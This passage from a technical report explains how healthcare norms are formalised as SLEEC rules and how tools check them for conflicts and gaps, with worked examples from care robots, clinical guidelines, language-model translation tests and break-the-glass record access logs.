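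The notation's use of "and" and "or" can also mislead whoever translates the rule. When a hospital authorizes a physician both to read a patient's record and to operate, the correct formula uses "or", because an authorization for "read or operate" splits into a separate authorization for each action. An authorization for "read and operate" would cover only the two together. A commitment splits on "and" instead, so a commitment to "read and operate" becomes a separate commitment to each action.

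### Triggers, time limits and exceptions

SLEEC rules are designed to include exceptions, called defeaters. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) developed the rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The initial rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's autonomy but may expose someone who is half dressed, so they add a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. The refusal might upset the user, so under a second defeater the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. The rule writers stop when further refinement no longer seems to help, though they can't be sure they have found every defeater.

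Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, turned this pattern into a formal language. The heart rule, with an exception for infection, might read:

```
when HeartExtracted
then AssignHeart within 6 hours otherwise {InformBoard}
unless infectionFound then HoldHeart
```

The `otherwise` part states the duty that follows a breach. When the six hours run out, the duty to inform the board replaces the duty to assign, so Chisholm's paradox doesn't arise. The curly brackets make the `unless` line apply to the assignment and not to the report.

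Events in this language carry no values, so `HeartExtracted` doesn't specify which heart. After one extraction, another can't trigger the rule until the response to the first has occurred. If surgeons extract two hearts within the same six hours, the hospital needs a separate copy of the rule for each.

| | Vázquez-Salceda's language | Directed norm | SLEEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Allocator | Allocator | Not named |
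| Accountable to | Only through a second norm | ONT | Not stated |
| Six-hour limit | Computed from the extraction | Hidden in a name | Stated |
| Exceptions | No listed form combines them with a deadline | Only as part of the antecedent | `unless` |
| If the heart is late | Separate record | The commitment is violated | `otherwise` |

The word "unless" is easy to misread. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that "assign the heart unless it is infected" does not forbid assigning an infected heart. Listeners tend to infer a ban, but the speaker could add "and if it is infected, ask the surgeon" without contradiction. Because the sentence does not specify what to do with an infected heart, the rule needs `then HoldHeart` to cover that case.

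Stacked defeaters are worse, because two published readings of them disagree. Suppose the hospital wants a surgeon to be able to accept an infected heart for a dying patient, and adds a line:

```
unless infectionFound then HoldHeart
unless recipientCritical then CallSurgeon
```

A healthy heart becomes available for a critically ill recipient. In the semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the software checks the last defeater first, and if that defeater is true, it overrides the rest of the rule whether or not the earlier defeaters are true. The program therefore calls the surgeon, and the duty to assign the heart disappears. In the translation by Troquard and colleagues, a later defeater counts only if all the earlier ones are true. Because there is no infection, the program ignores the surgeon line, and the heart must be assigned within six hours.

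Troquard and colleagues' reading is the sensible one here, but it would be dangerous if the last line were `unless consentWithdrawn then StopAllocation`. If there were no infection, the program would never check whether consent had been withdrawn, and it would assign a heart that the hospital had no right to use.

The problem is not visible in the curtains rule because its first and last responses are the same, so a dressed but distressed user gets open curtains on either reading. Prose descriptions can also obscure it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes defeaters as evaluated from top to bottom with the last taking priority, which fits both readings. Rule writers can avoid the problem by writing each later condition so that it is true only when the earlier ones are, as in `infectionFound and recipientCritical`.

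*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) works through the rules of a care robot called ALMI. It calls for giving a set of rules a formal semantics before checking them for conflicts. A hospital should also make sure that the checker and the agent use the same semantics.

### From legal words to checkable facts

A correct formula still has to connect with something the software can observe. Take another of Vázquez-Salceda's norms, which forbids the allocator to assign an organ until the hospital has ensured its quality:

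```
FORBIDDEN((allocator DO assign(organ, recipient))
  IF NOT(hospital DONE ensure_quality(organ)))
```

He recognises that an action in a norm may be too abstract for any agent to perform directly, so designers must translate it into concrete actions. For a heart, these might be a blood-group test, an infection screen and an ultrasound scan. But when he develops this example far enough to detect violations, he leaves `ensure_quality` as it is and considers further refinement unnecessary, which skips the hardest step.

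Even with a list of tests, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough, as the donor hospital's coordinator did in Catalonia. Software can verify that an authorised person recorded a decision after the tests were done, but not that the decision was right. Vázquez-Salceda sorts conditions by how hard they are to check, from those the platform can test at any moment to those it should test at random or when it is less busy, such as at night. His scale measures how much computation each check takes, so it doesn't cover clinical judgement.

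The rule also needs to define when the six hours start. Extraction might be "done" when the surgeons cut off the heart's blood supply or when they lift the heart out of the chest, and the six hours run from whichever moment the hospital records.

A rule may also depend on a fact that nobody knows yet. Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that when an agent queries a measure, such as whether a person is nearby, the answer is always available immediately, but a laboratory result often isn't. If `infectionFound` can only be true or false, a value of false could mean that the screen was negative or that the result hasn't come back. The logic programs of Troquard and colleagues have a similar default. If the program contains no statement that the user is dressed, it treats the user as undressed. This default is cautious when the rule is about curtains, but it would also treat an untested heart as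 free of infection. It would be safer to make the rule depend on a positive fact, such as `screenedClear`.

Townsend and colleagues use proxies for abstract principles. A robot can't sense respect for autonomy, so the user's consent stands in for it. They also have roboticists list what the agent can detect and do, because a rule about facial expressions is useless to a robot that can't recognise them. They accept that some meaning is lost, and that a set of privacy rules, for example, won't capture everything privacy means. They don't see it as a drawback that people make these choices, in consultation with users, carers, lawyers and others.

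Legal definitions also vary by jurisdiction and can differ from medical ones. For example, blood is a tissue in medicine but not in Spanish tissue law. Suppose a norm requires tissue banks to log every tissue they send abroad. A program that uses the medical definition would wrongly apply this norm to blood in Spain. If the programmers fix this by removing blood from the definition, a doctor who searches for all tissues from an infected donor will miss the blood.

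Vázquez-Salceda proposes connecting the separate vocabularies by placing one context, such as Spain, inside another, such as the European Union. The Spanish definition of blood would then link to the European one, and a Spanish agent could communicate with a Dutch agent in terms that both inherit from European law. The design is sensible, but he presents it as something the field still needs to build. Someone who knows both bodies of law would also have to write each link and revise it when either law changes.

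### How well do language models translate policy?

All this handwork is expensive, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. Kaewsawee and colleagues tested a system called PolicyKG on five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. The documents run to 81 pages and 1,663 sentences, in which the system found 443 rules. A small open model, Mistral 7B, labels each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition and writes it as a deontic formula. Ordinary code then converts the formula into a constraint that can be checked against a database. Compared with human labels, the model made these errors in the labelling step:

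| Kind of rule | Rules | Wrongly labelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Permission | 75 | 26 | 34.7% |
| Prohibition | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| All | 443 | 58 | 13.1% |

The overall figure overstates how well the system performs, because most of the rules are obligations, which are easier. The system turned 22 of the 75 permissions into obligations. In a transplant policy, this error would change "the surgeon may refuse the organ" to "the surgeon must refuse the organ".

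The next step, writing the formula, failed for 92 of the 443 rules, or 20.8%. Kaewsawee and colleagues found none among these that needed a more powerful logic. Most were long or awkward sentences with several clauses or embedded bullet points. For these rules, the system generates the constraint directly from the English. On 69 constraints for which the team had test cases, precision was 97.7% and recall 77.8%, so the constraints seldom raised a false alarm but missed more than a fifth of what they should have caught. The team built the reference answers itself, which may have inflated these figures somewhat.

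The model performed much worse on unfamiliar legal language. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on 200 clauses from lease contracts, and its score for permissions fell to 0.038. Leases grant permissions with phrases like "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of a duty. A hospital that combines national law, insurance contracts and its own handbook would have the same mixture of styles.

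Kaewsawee and colleagues also tested whether the system would use the standard names for legal concepts, using 15 rules from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation. The names have to match because a constraint that refers to `transfersData` matches nothing in a database that calls it `DataTransfer`. The model got 1 of the 15 names right without help and 11 when the system gave it a list of approved names to choose from. Four were still wrong, and 15 rules is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a good vocabulary list matters a great deal. For a hospital, this is the same list of definitions that Vázquez-Salceda wanted for each jurisdiction.

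These error rates probably overstate the problem for the best current models, which are far more capable than Mistral 7B. They also come from tests on a university handbook, not clinical text.

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) uses a language model to convert guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into logic rules. The guidelines come from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The worked examples given to the model come only from the pancreatic cancer guideline, so the lung cancer guideline tests whether the method works for another disease. Different formulas can be equally correct, so instead of using an answer key, reviewers judge whether each rule has the right clinical conditions and recommendation, and sort it into one of five categories. This assessment is more useful to a hospital than a score for labels, since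 a rule can be correctly labelled as an obligation and still apply to the wrong patients.

A hospital could also skip the translation and have a model apply the written guideline directly to each patient. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares that approach with fixed rules on the same inputs and examines how to divide the work between them. Fixed rules have one practical advantage regardless of accuracy, which is that a clinician who notices that "may refuse" has become "must refuse" can correct the formula once, before the software applies it to anyone.

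## What happens when two rules conflict?

A norm conflict occurs when an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. This can happen in a hospital's software even when each rule is correct on its own. Tools can now find many such conflicts before the software goes into use. Resolving them is harder, partly because the principles lawyers use to rank conflicting laws work poorly for medical rules.

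### Kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is between an obligation and a prohibition. If one rule requires a care robot to call for help and another forbids the call, the robot can't comply with both. A permission and a prohibition don't conflict in this strict sense, because an agent can comply with both by doing nothing. But staff still can't tell whether the action is allowed.

Duties can also compete for time. Suppose a nurse has to start infusions for two patients within the next ten minutes, and each takes eight minutes to set up. The rules don't contradict each other, and two nurses could start both infusions on time.

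Rules from different authorities can conflict in either of these ways, and then nobody has the power to rewrite both. *Requirements and compliance in legal systems* gives the example of a patient who pays for a doctor's note by credit card. The payment falls under both a provincial law on health-care privacy and a federal privacy law for commercial activity. The two laws may well agree here, but they were drafted separately, so someone has to check whether they do.

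Some conflicts are permanent and others depend on circumstances. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request but must not open them for 40 minutes after one. The robot can never follow the first rule without breaking the second, which the paper calls a vacuous conflict. A situational conflict arises only in particular circumstances, so people who review the rules by hand can easily overlook it.

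### A fall and a smoke alarm

In the ALMI project, researchers prototyped a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It can fetch ingredients and give reminders while someone cooks pasta, and it can call emergency support after a fall or in a fire. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* lists two rules for it that matter here:

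- R2: After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
- R3: After a fall, it must call within four minutes. If the person doesn't assent (the measure `humanAssents` is false), it must instead refrain from calling for four minutes.

The second half of R3 protects the person's autonomy, since someone who has slipped and is unhurt may not want strangers in the house.

Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*. R2 requires a call at some point between *a* and *a* + 2, and R3 forbids a call at any point between 0 and 4. The robot cannot comply with both rules if the whole of R2's window lies inside the ban:

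0 ≤ *a* and *a* + 2 ≤ 4, so 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 2

Compliance is therefore impossible if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. (The paper's text gives the ban as three minutes instead of four, which would reduce this period to one minute.) Compliance is also impossible if the alarm sounds up to two minutes before the fall and the robot has not called before the fall, because the rest of R2's window lies inside the ban.

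If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the rules don't conflict, because the robot can call between minutes four and five. But the robot must still wait a minute in a house that may be on fire, which shows that rules can require something foolish even when they don't conflict.

R3's second fault is that it bans the robot from calling when the person is unconscious. An unconscious person cannot assent, so `humanAssents` is false and the ban applies. The robot must not call when a call is most urgent, and R3 doesn't require it to call once the ban ends. The paper calls this over-restrictiveness: the rules prevent the system from doing something it exists to do. The revised rule, R3', keeps the duty to call within four minutes but changes the exception to address both faults. The ban now applies only if the person is responsive (a new measure, `userResponsive`) and doesn't assent,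 and it lasts one minute instead of four.

When the person is unconscious, the ban no longer applies and the robot has to call within four minutes. This repair also requires the robot to establish whether the person is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

The shorter ban deals with the smoke alarm. A one-minute ban cannot cover a two-minute window, so the robot can always comply if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall or later. For a responsive person who refuses help, the two versions compare as follows:

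| Smoke alarm | Call due by | With R3 | With R3' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ minutes before the fall, no call yet | Minute ½ | Impossible | Impossible |
| ½ minute before the fall, no call yet | Minute 1½ | Impossible | Possible after minute 1 |
| At the fall | Minute 2 | Impossible | Possible after minute 1 |
| 2 minutes after the fall | Minute 4 | Impossible | Possible at once |
| 3 minutes after the fall | Minute 5 | Possible after minute 4 | Possible at once |

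The repair does not cover the first row. If the alarm sounded between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot hasn't called, R2's deadline passes before the ban ends. A robot that calls as soon as it detects the alarm avoids this problem, but R2 allows it to wait. By Feng and colleagues' definition, the case in the first row is still a situational conflict.

The repair also has a drawback. R3' shortens the ban from four minutes to one after every fall, although the change was needed only for the rare fall during a fire. Someone who wants a few minutes to get up alone now has one minute before the robot may call.

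In the paper's description of the finished robot, a guardrail (a check on the robot's actions while it runs) blocks the call unless a higher-priority trigger such as a smoke alarm applies. This looks like a better answer, because the designers could have kept the four-minute ban and also closed the gap in the first row. But neither R2 nor R3' includes this priority, so a tool that checks the written rules can't account for it.

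### Checking two rules at a time

SLEEC-TK, a toolkit developed by Getir Yaman and colleagues, compares rules in pairs. It turns each rule into a small process that allows only some sequences of events. It then runs the two processes side by side, so that an event they share can happen only if both allow it. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, looks for a state in which no event can happen or only time can pass. If it finds one, the rules conflict, and the tool reports the sequence of events that led there.

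With R2 and R3, the sequence would be a fall, a refusal, an alarm and then 120 ticks of a one-second clock. R2 then stops the clock until the robot has called, but R3 prevents the robot from calling.

The toolkit checks only pairs of rules that have an event in common. For a dressing robot with 21 rules, this reduced the number of pairs to check from 210 to 49. The toolkit found three conflicts and six redundancies (cases where obeying one rule always means obeying another). For a firefighting drone with 17 rules, it found eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant ones. The experts who had written the rules confirmed that all of these were real.

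Running time is a weakness of these checks. On a large server, checking the dressing robot's rules for conflicts and redundancies took up to about 38 minutes. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made every deadline four times as long, it took more than five hours. At eight times the length, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours. The number of states grows with every tick of the clock because the robot's measurements can change at each one. The dressing rules mostly use deadlines of a minute or two, so a rule like the six-hour limit for assigning a heart would take far longer to check. A coarser clock would help. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest using the largest tick that divides evenly into all the deadlines in a pair of rules, but they had not implemented this.

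### Checking the whole set

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rule set into one logical formula about events and times. A satisfiability checker then searches for a timeline that makes the formula true. To test whether a rule has a vacuous conflict, the tool adds the statement that the rule's trigger occurs. If no timeline fits, triggering the rule always leads to a violation. To find a situational conflict, the tool searches for a partial timeline in which nobody has broken a rule so far, a rule has just come into force, and other duties already block what that rule requires.

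When no timeline exists, the checker produces a proof. The tool traces the proof back to the original rules and highlights the clauses responsible, so a lawyer or nurse can see which wording causes the conflict without reading formal logic.

LEGOS-SLEEC also compares the rules with what people want the system to do or avoid. Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of calling. These rules don't conflict, but if the robot's designers want it to stay with the person for half an hour, the rules are over-restrictive, because the robot has to leave by minute 25. The opposite fault is insufficiency, where an agent can follow every rule and still do something its designers wanted to prevent.

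One of the dressing robot's own rules shows why insufficiency matters:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent before calling support, except in an emergency. But in their semantics, the last true defeater overrides the others, and `emergency` has no response attached, so the rule doesn't require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. A conflict check can't detect this, because a rule that requires no action can't conflict with another rule. An insufficiency check could detect it, but only if someone had listed "emergency and no call" as a concern.

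Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine systems. Teams that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for them and reviewed the rules by hand first. The tool then found no vacuous conflicts, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 genuine gaps (cases of insufficiency). It reported six more gaps that the teams judged spurious. Four of the nine systems were for health or social care:

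| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Genuine gaps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI home robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Patient monitoring with body sensors | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 46 |
| Emergency department triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 |

The checks took 20 to 46 seconds per system on a laptop. Feng and colleagues used different rules from Getir Yaman and colleagues, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter to people who want to check a rule while still discussing it.

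Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts a system could measure, which probably explains why careful reviewers had missed them. The teams said starting with the tool would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. The team members were co-authors checking their own rules, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool.

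*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) later made the conflict reports easier to read by removing irrelevant measurements, which made up more than 80% of the total. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved conflicts faster with the new reports than with the old ones. The trial was very small, and each person used the two versions on different sets of rules.

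Both tools have blind spots. LEGOS-SLEEC doesn't look for what Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts, in which no response is directly blocked, so a clean report doesn't prove that the rules are free of conflict. The check for over-restrictiveness covers only the purposes that someone has thought to list. That may be why the 2024 study found no such fault in ALMI while the later paper describes one, although the rules also changed in between. (In the version that Kolyakov and colleagues show, the ban on calling lasts ten minutes and the smoke alarm allows five.)

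Neither tool would detect the conflict facing the nurse with two infusions. In the SLEEC language, events take no time and rules don't specify who has to act, so two duties to start different infusions are treated as compatible however few nurses are on the ward. A hospital would need a scheduling model to find such conflicts.

### Patients with several diseases

The largest measured sets of conflicting medical rules come from clinical guidelines. Specialists usually write a guideline for one disease, but many patients have several diseases. Guidelines recommend treatments but seldom strictly oblige doctors to give them, so two conflicting recommendations become a norm conflict only when software or a hospital treats them as duties. A doctor who must choose between them faces much the same problem either way.

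The best-known early measurement is a British study, *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015). It examined the drugs recommended by the NICE guidelines for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression, looking for potentially serious interactions with 11 other common conditions and with the drugs recommended for those conditions. Medical Xpress' *Clinical guidelines study finds potentially serious drug clashes* (2015) reports the main finding that following the 12 guidelines blindly would often lead to potentially serious drug interactions. The guidelines themselves pointed out few of the drug-drug interactions, according to the NHS's *Drug disease and drug drug interactions*. The true number of interactions may be higher, since the study covered only a selection of guidelines and left out treatment for acute conditions.

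Eleven years later, the guidelines still contain little advice about combinations of conditions. Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues reviewed 56 NICE guidelines in *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (2026). All but one gave some advice about a coexisting condition, but only 11 referred explicitly to patients with multiple long-term conditions, and none had a section on them. The guidelines covered 379 (9%) of the 4,256 possible pairings of a guideline's main disease with another condition. Coverage was 30% when both conditions affected the same organ system and 7% when they didn't.

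These figures show how often guidelines don't mention a second disease, not how often their recommendations conflict. Many of the pairings need no special advice, and Pretorius and colleagues don't expect every guideline to cover every condition. But when a guideline doesn't mention a disease, its recommendations appear to apply to patients who have it, and many conflicts arise this way.

Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, automated the search for conflicts between recommendations. They used 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also prescribe to protect the heart and kidneys. A language model turns each recommendation into a condition and an action, such as "if the patient has symptomatic low blood pressure, don't give the drug". A logic solver called Z3 then checks, two rules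 at a time, whether one patient could meet both conditions and whether the actions are incompatible.

The translation step was the weak point. An expert checked 565 rules and found 80.1% correct. In more than half of the faulty ones, the model had lost context, for instance by leaving out "has type 2 diabetes" because only the section heading mentioned it. The rule then applied to far too many patients. Xie and Du corrected these errors by hand before they counted the conflicts:

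| How the two conditions relate | Conflicting pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap, but neither includes the other | 2,442 | Recommend the drug for diabetes with kidney disease; rule it out for symptomatic low blood pressure |
| One includes the other | 115 | Avoid metformin when a measure of kidney function is below 45; rule it out below 30 |
| They are the same | 37 | Continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop it in patients on dialysis |

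By these counts, 94% of the conflicts affect only patients who meet two separate conditions at once (the paper's abstract gives 90.6%), and direct contradictions about the same patients are rare.

The total of 2,594 probably makes the guidelines look worse than they are. It counts pairs of conflicting rules, so a single warning about low blood pressure can add dozens of conflicts. Doctors would also interpret many of these pairs correctly, because they take "give this drug" to mean "give this drug unless there is a reason not to". Software that applies the rules literally would not make that exception, so the count is a fair indication of the problem for software.

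Without hand correction, the system scored an F1 of 0.861 at detecting conflicts in a test set of rule pairs. GPT-5, working from the text alone, scored 0.298 and found fewer than one conflict in five. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. The test also favoured the system somewhat, because Xie and Du built the set from the system's own output and had clinical experts correct it, so conflicts the system never proposed were unlikely to be included. Still, it makes sense to use a solver to check whether two conditions can overlap, since this is a matter of logic once the translation is correct.

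### Ways of settling a conflict

Lawyers traditionally use three principles to resolve conflicts between laws. The higher authority prevails over the lower, the later rule over the earlier, and the more specific rule over the general one. Software can apply all three if it has each rule's source, date and conditions.

Preferring the rule from the higher authority works well when a national law conflicts with a hospital handbook. It doesn't help with the SGLT2 guidelines, because separate medical societies for diabetes, cardiology, nephrology and geriatrics wrote them, and none outranks the others. The principle can also favour a broad national rule whose drafters never considered the case over a local rule written for exactly that case.

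Preferring the later rule works for successive editions of the same guideline. Xie and Du think that some of the 37 direct contradictions reflect differences between versions, and choosing the later version would resolve those. The date means very little when the guidelines cover different diseases. In Pretorius and colleagues' review, the oldest guideline was on social anxiety disorder (2013) and the newest on endometriosis (2024). For a patient with both conditions, it would be absurd to follow the endometriosis guideline in every conflict because it came out later.

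The more specific rule is often the better one in medicine, since it usually reflects knowledge about a particular group of patients. But the principle of preferring it applies only when one rule's conditions include the other's. It could settle at most 115 of the 2,594 conflicts that Xie and Du counted, or about 4%. (Their formal definitions seem to leave out some pairs that specificity already settles, so it may help more often than that.) Following the more specific rule can also be a mistake. In ALMI's R3, the ban on calling without assent is more specific than the duty to call, and the ban left unconscious people without help.

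Explicit priorities avoid these problems by letting people rank the rules directly, as the policy system AgenticRei does for software agents. Few would object to ranking a smoke alarm above a refusal of help. Ranking 2,442 pairs of treatment rules one by one would be much harder, so Xie and Du call for a general hierarchy of medical problems. Such a hierarchy would ignore how severe each problem is unless its designers included severity. Low blood pressure that makes a patient collapse is a strong reason to withhold a drug, but occasional dizziness may not outweigh years of kidney protection.

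Narrowing a rule's scope, as R3' does with `userResponsive`, puts the resolution in the rule itself, where a tool can check it. The teams in Feng and colleagues' study also usually fixed faults by rewriting the rules. About 60% of their changes, which covered faults of all kinds, added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. However, the agent must be able to detect each new condition, and the condition may introduce errors of its own. A conscious person who is deaf might not answer the robot's question, and the robot would then call for help against that person's wishes. Someone has to decide whether to accept that error, though most people would consider it the safer one.

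The remaining option is to ask a person, as CREDO did by leaving every decision to the clinicians. This is probably best when there is time and the right person is available. But ALMI may have less than two minutes, and the person whose wishes matter may be unconscious. Contacting a remote carer for a decision could itself be the call for help that the person refused. Asking is also impractical if conflicts are frequent, because a doctor asked dozens of questions about each patient will soon stop reading them.

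A sensible approach for a care robot is to narrow the rules as far as its sensors allow, rank the few emergencies that must override everything else, and ask a person about whatever can wait. The lawyers' principles are more useful for maintaining the rule book, for example by removing outdated editions, than for deciding what to do for a particular patient.

### Bad drafting and real disagreement

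Some conflicts come from how the rules were drafted and are easy to resolve once someone notices them. The dressing robot's three conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts deleted one rule from each pair, and nobody had to compromise. Similarly, no one wanted the robot in ALMI to leave an unconscious person on the floor, but the drafters had not thought of that case. Some of the guideline conflicts also come from vocabulary, as when one rule uses "avoid" for metformin and another uses "contraindicated" for a subgroup of the same patients.

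Other conflicts remain however well people write the rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors patients' vital signs, including outdoors. The tool LEGOS-SLEEC showed that the system would get stuck if a patient changed the terms of consent during outdoor tracking. The new terms require the tracking to stop, but stopping it defeats the goal of monitoring the patient's health. The tool identified the two rules and when they conflict, but it couldn't determine how much risk the patient may accept in exchange for privacy.

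The same tool can raise a question of values even when it finds no conflict. When Feng and colleagues' teams reviewed the reported gaps, they had to discuss whether it is bad that patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health. One could see this as a fault in the rules or a right of the patient, depending on what one thinks the system is for.

Experts may also disagree about evidence. NICE advises against graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), while a report by the German institute IQWiG takes the opposing position. *ARCagent* (2026) presents a system that answers clinical questions and keeps a registry of such disagreements. If a clinician asks whether a patient with ME/CFS can exercise, the system retrieves both documents and shows their positions side by side. For cognitive behavioural therapy, it should also explain why the two bodies drew different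 conclusions from the same trial. Showing both positions is more honest than choosing one by date or authority, although the clinician still has to decide what to tell the patient.

The two kinds of conflict are not always easy to tell apart at first. The conflict between R2 and R3 looks like a drafting fault, because nearly everyone would want the robot to call for help in a fire. But the length of the ban after an ordinary fall involves a real conflict between safety and autonomy, and the repair cut it from four minutes to one as a side effect. A team that treats every conflict as a technical fault can settle a question of values without noticing.

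*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* lists value conflicts among the field's open problems and calls for ways to help the people affected negotiate a ranking of values. If they can't agree, the developers may have to cancel the robot, according to the paper.

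## Can rules protect patient records without blocking emergency care?

Rules can protect patient records without blocking emergency care if clinicians can override them in an emergency and someone reviews the overrides afterwards. Many hospitals allow this, but log studies and audits from Portugal, Norway and Australia suggest that overrides are rarely reviewed and that clinicians often use them in ordinary work.

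### Liveness and safety

Computer scientists call a system live if something good always happens eventually, and safe if nothing bad ever happens. Norms cannot guarantee either property when the people and agents they govern can break them. Kafalı and colleagues therefore weaken both definitions in KONT, their method for comparing rule sets. They call a rule set live if either something good eventually happens or someone is accountable for an infraction, and safe if nothing bad ever happens without someone being accountable for it.

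For example, a hospital may require that physicians can always open their patients' records, with the network administrators accountable for any downtime. It may also require that nobody discloses a patient's health information, with the hospital's administration accountable for any disclosure. By this definition, a rule set can count as safe even if data leaks, so how well the rules work in practice depends heavily on whether anyone is actually held to account.

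KONT's smallest example has two norms, written in the notation that names who is accountable to whom:

```
a(physician, hospital, consent, open_record)
a(patient, hospital, true, consent)
```

The hospital authorizes the patient to consent at any time, and the physician to open a record once the patient consents. But the physician can open the record only if the situation allows each party to act, which depends on what the paper calls the operating mode. The patient can consent in regular practice, but may be unconscious in a medical emergency, in which case the patient can't consent and the physician can't open the record.

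Nobody has broken a rule in the emergency. The hospital owes the physician access only after consent, and there was no consent. The physician has to treat the patient without the record and nobody answers for it, so the rule set fails even the weakened test for liveness. (The paper's formal definition doesn't quite deliver this result. The patient's authorization to consent has no conditions, and as printed that is enough to make consent available in every mode. The example works only if the patient must also be able to consent.)

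The same test can be applied to other conditions for opening a record:

| Condition for access | Regular practice | Patient unconscious | Login server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient consents | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Physician logs in | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Patient consents or there is an emergency | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A hospital that compared the first two conditions only in regular practice would find no difference between them. KONT compares whole rule sets in the same way, one mode at a time. One set is at least as flexible as another if it makes possible everything the other does. KONT compares sets on liveness by their commitments to desired outcomes, such as treating the patient, and on safety by their prohibitions on undesired ones, such as disclosure.

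### Scores for an emergency

The paper's experiment is about surgery, not records. It compares strict rules, which never let outside physicians operate, with relaxed rules that admit them during a medical emergency or a server failure. Two scores measure the result:

liveness = procedures the rules support ÷ all procedures

safety = 1 − (procedures by outside physicians ÷ procedures the rules support)

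| Rules | Score | Regular practice | Medical emergency | Server failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Liveness | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Strict | Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed | Liveness | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Relaxed | Safety | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

In the emergency, the strict rules support five of the 48 procedures. The relaxed rules support 35, and outside physicians would perform 30 of those.

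The liveness scores show why every mode should be checked, since the two rule sets look identical in regular practice. The safety scores are much less convincing because they count every operation by an outside physician as a bad outcome, whether or not it harms the patient or anyone is held accountable for it. During a server failure, the strict rules get a safety score of 1.00 because no operations can take place, although the formula would then divide zero by zero. The paper also argues that admitting experts with a state-wide login doesn't reduce safety, but relaxing the rules in this way lowers the safety score from 1.00 to 0.14. The experiment used a prototype and generated data, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure what happens in hospitals.

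Kafalı and colleagues also point out that some changes improve both liveness and safety. With a central registry of physicians' credentials, a hospital could quickly verify outside doctors in an emergency and forbid anyone without credentials to open records. It makes sense to look for such changes before accepting a trade-off.

### Breaking the glass

If a rule allows access in an emergency, someone has to decide whether there is one, and often only the clinician treating the patient can do so in time. Many record systems therefore have a "break-the-glass" function. The system first refuses access, then lets the clinician override the refusal by giving a reason, and logs the override so that someone can audit it later. Some US systems also ask for additional authentication, as the American Medical Association explains in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*

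This is close to KONT's idea of safety. The software no longer prevents the access, but the clinician has to answer for it. If nobody reads the log, nobody holds the clinician accountable, and the function protects privacy only by discouraging people from opening records.

The São João Hospital in Porto used break-the-glass for genetic reports, which Portuguese law restricts to professionals whose specialty involves genetics. From May 2009, anyone outside the authorised group who tried to open a report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to choose or write a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, counted 6,175 attempts to open reports up to the end of 2012. People outside the group made 5,608 of these attempts (91%). After the warning, they went ahead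 3,071 times (55%) and gave up 2,537 times (45%).

The warning clearly deterred people, but the log can't show whether those who gave up were just curious or needed the result to treat someone. People outside the group still made 84% of the completed accesses, the same share as in the 18 months before the hospital introduced the warning.

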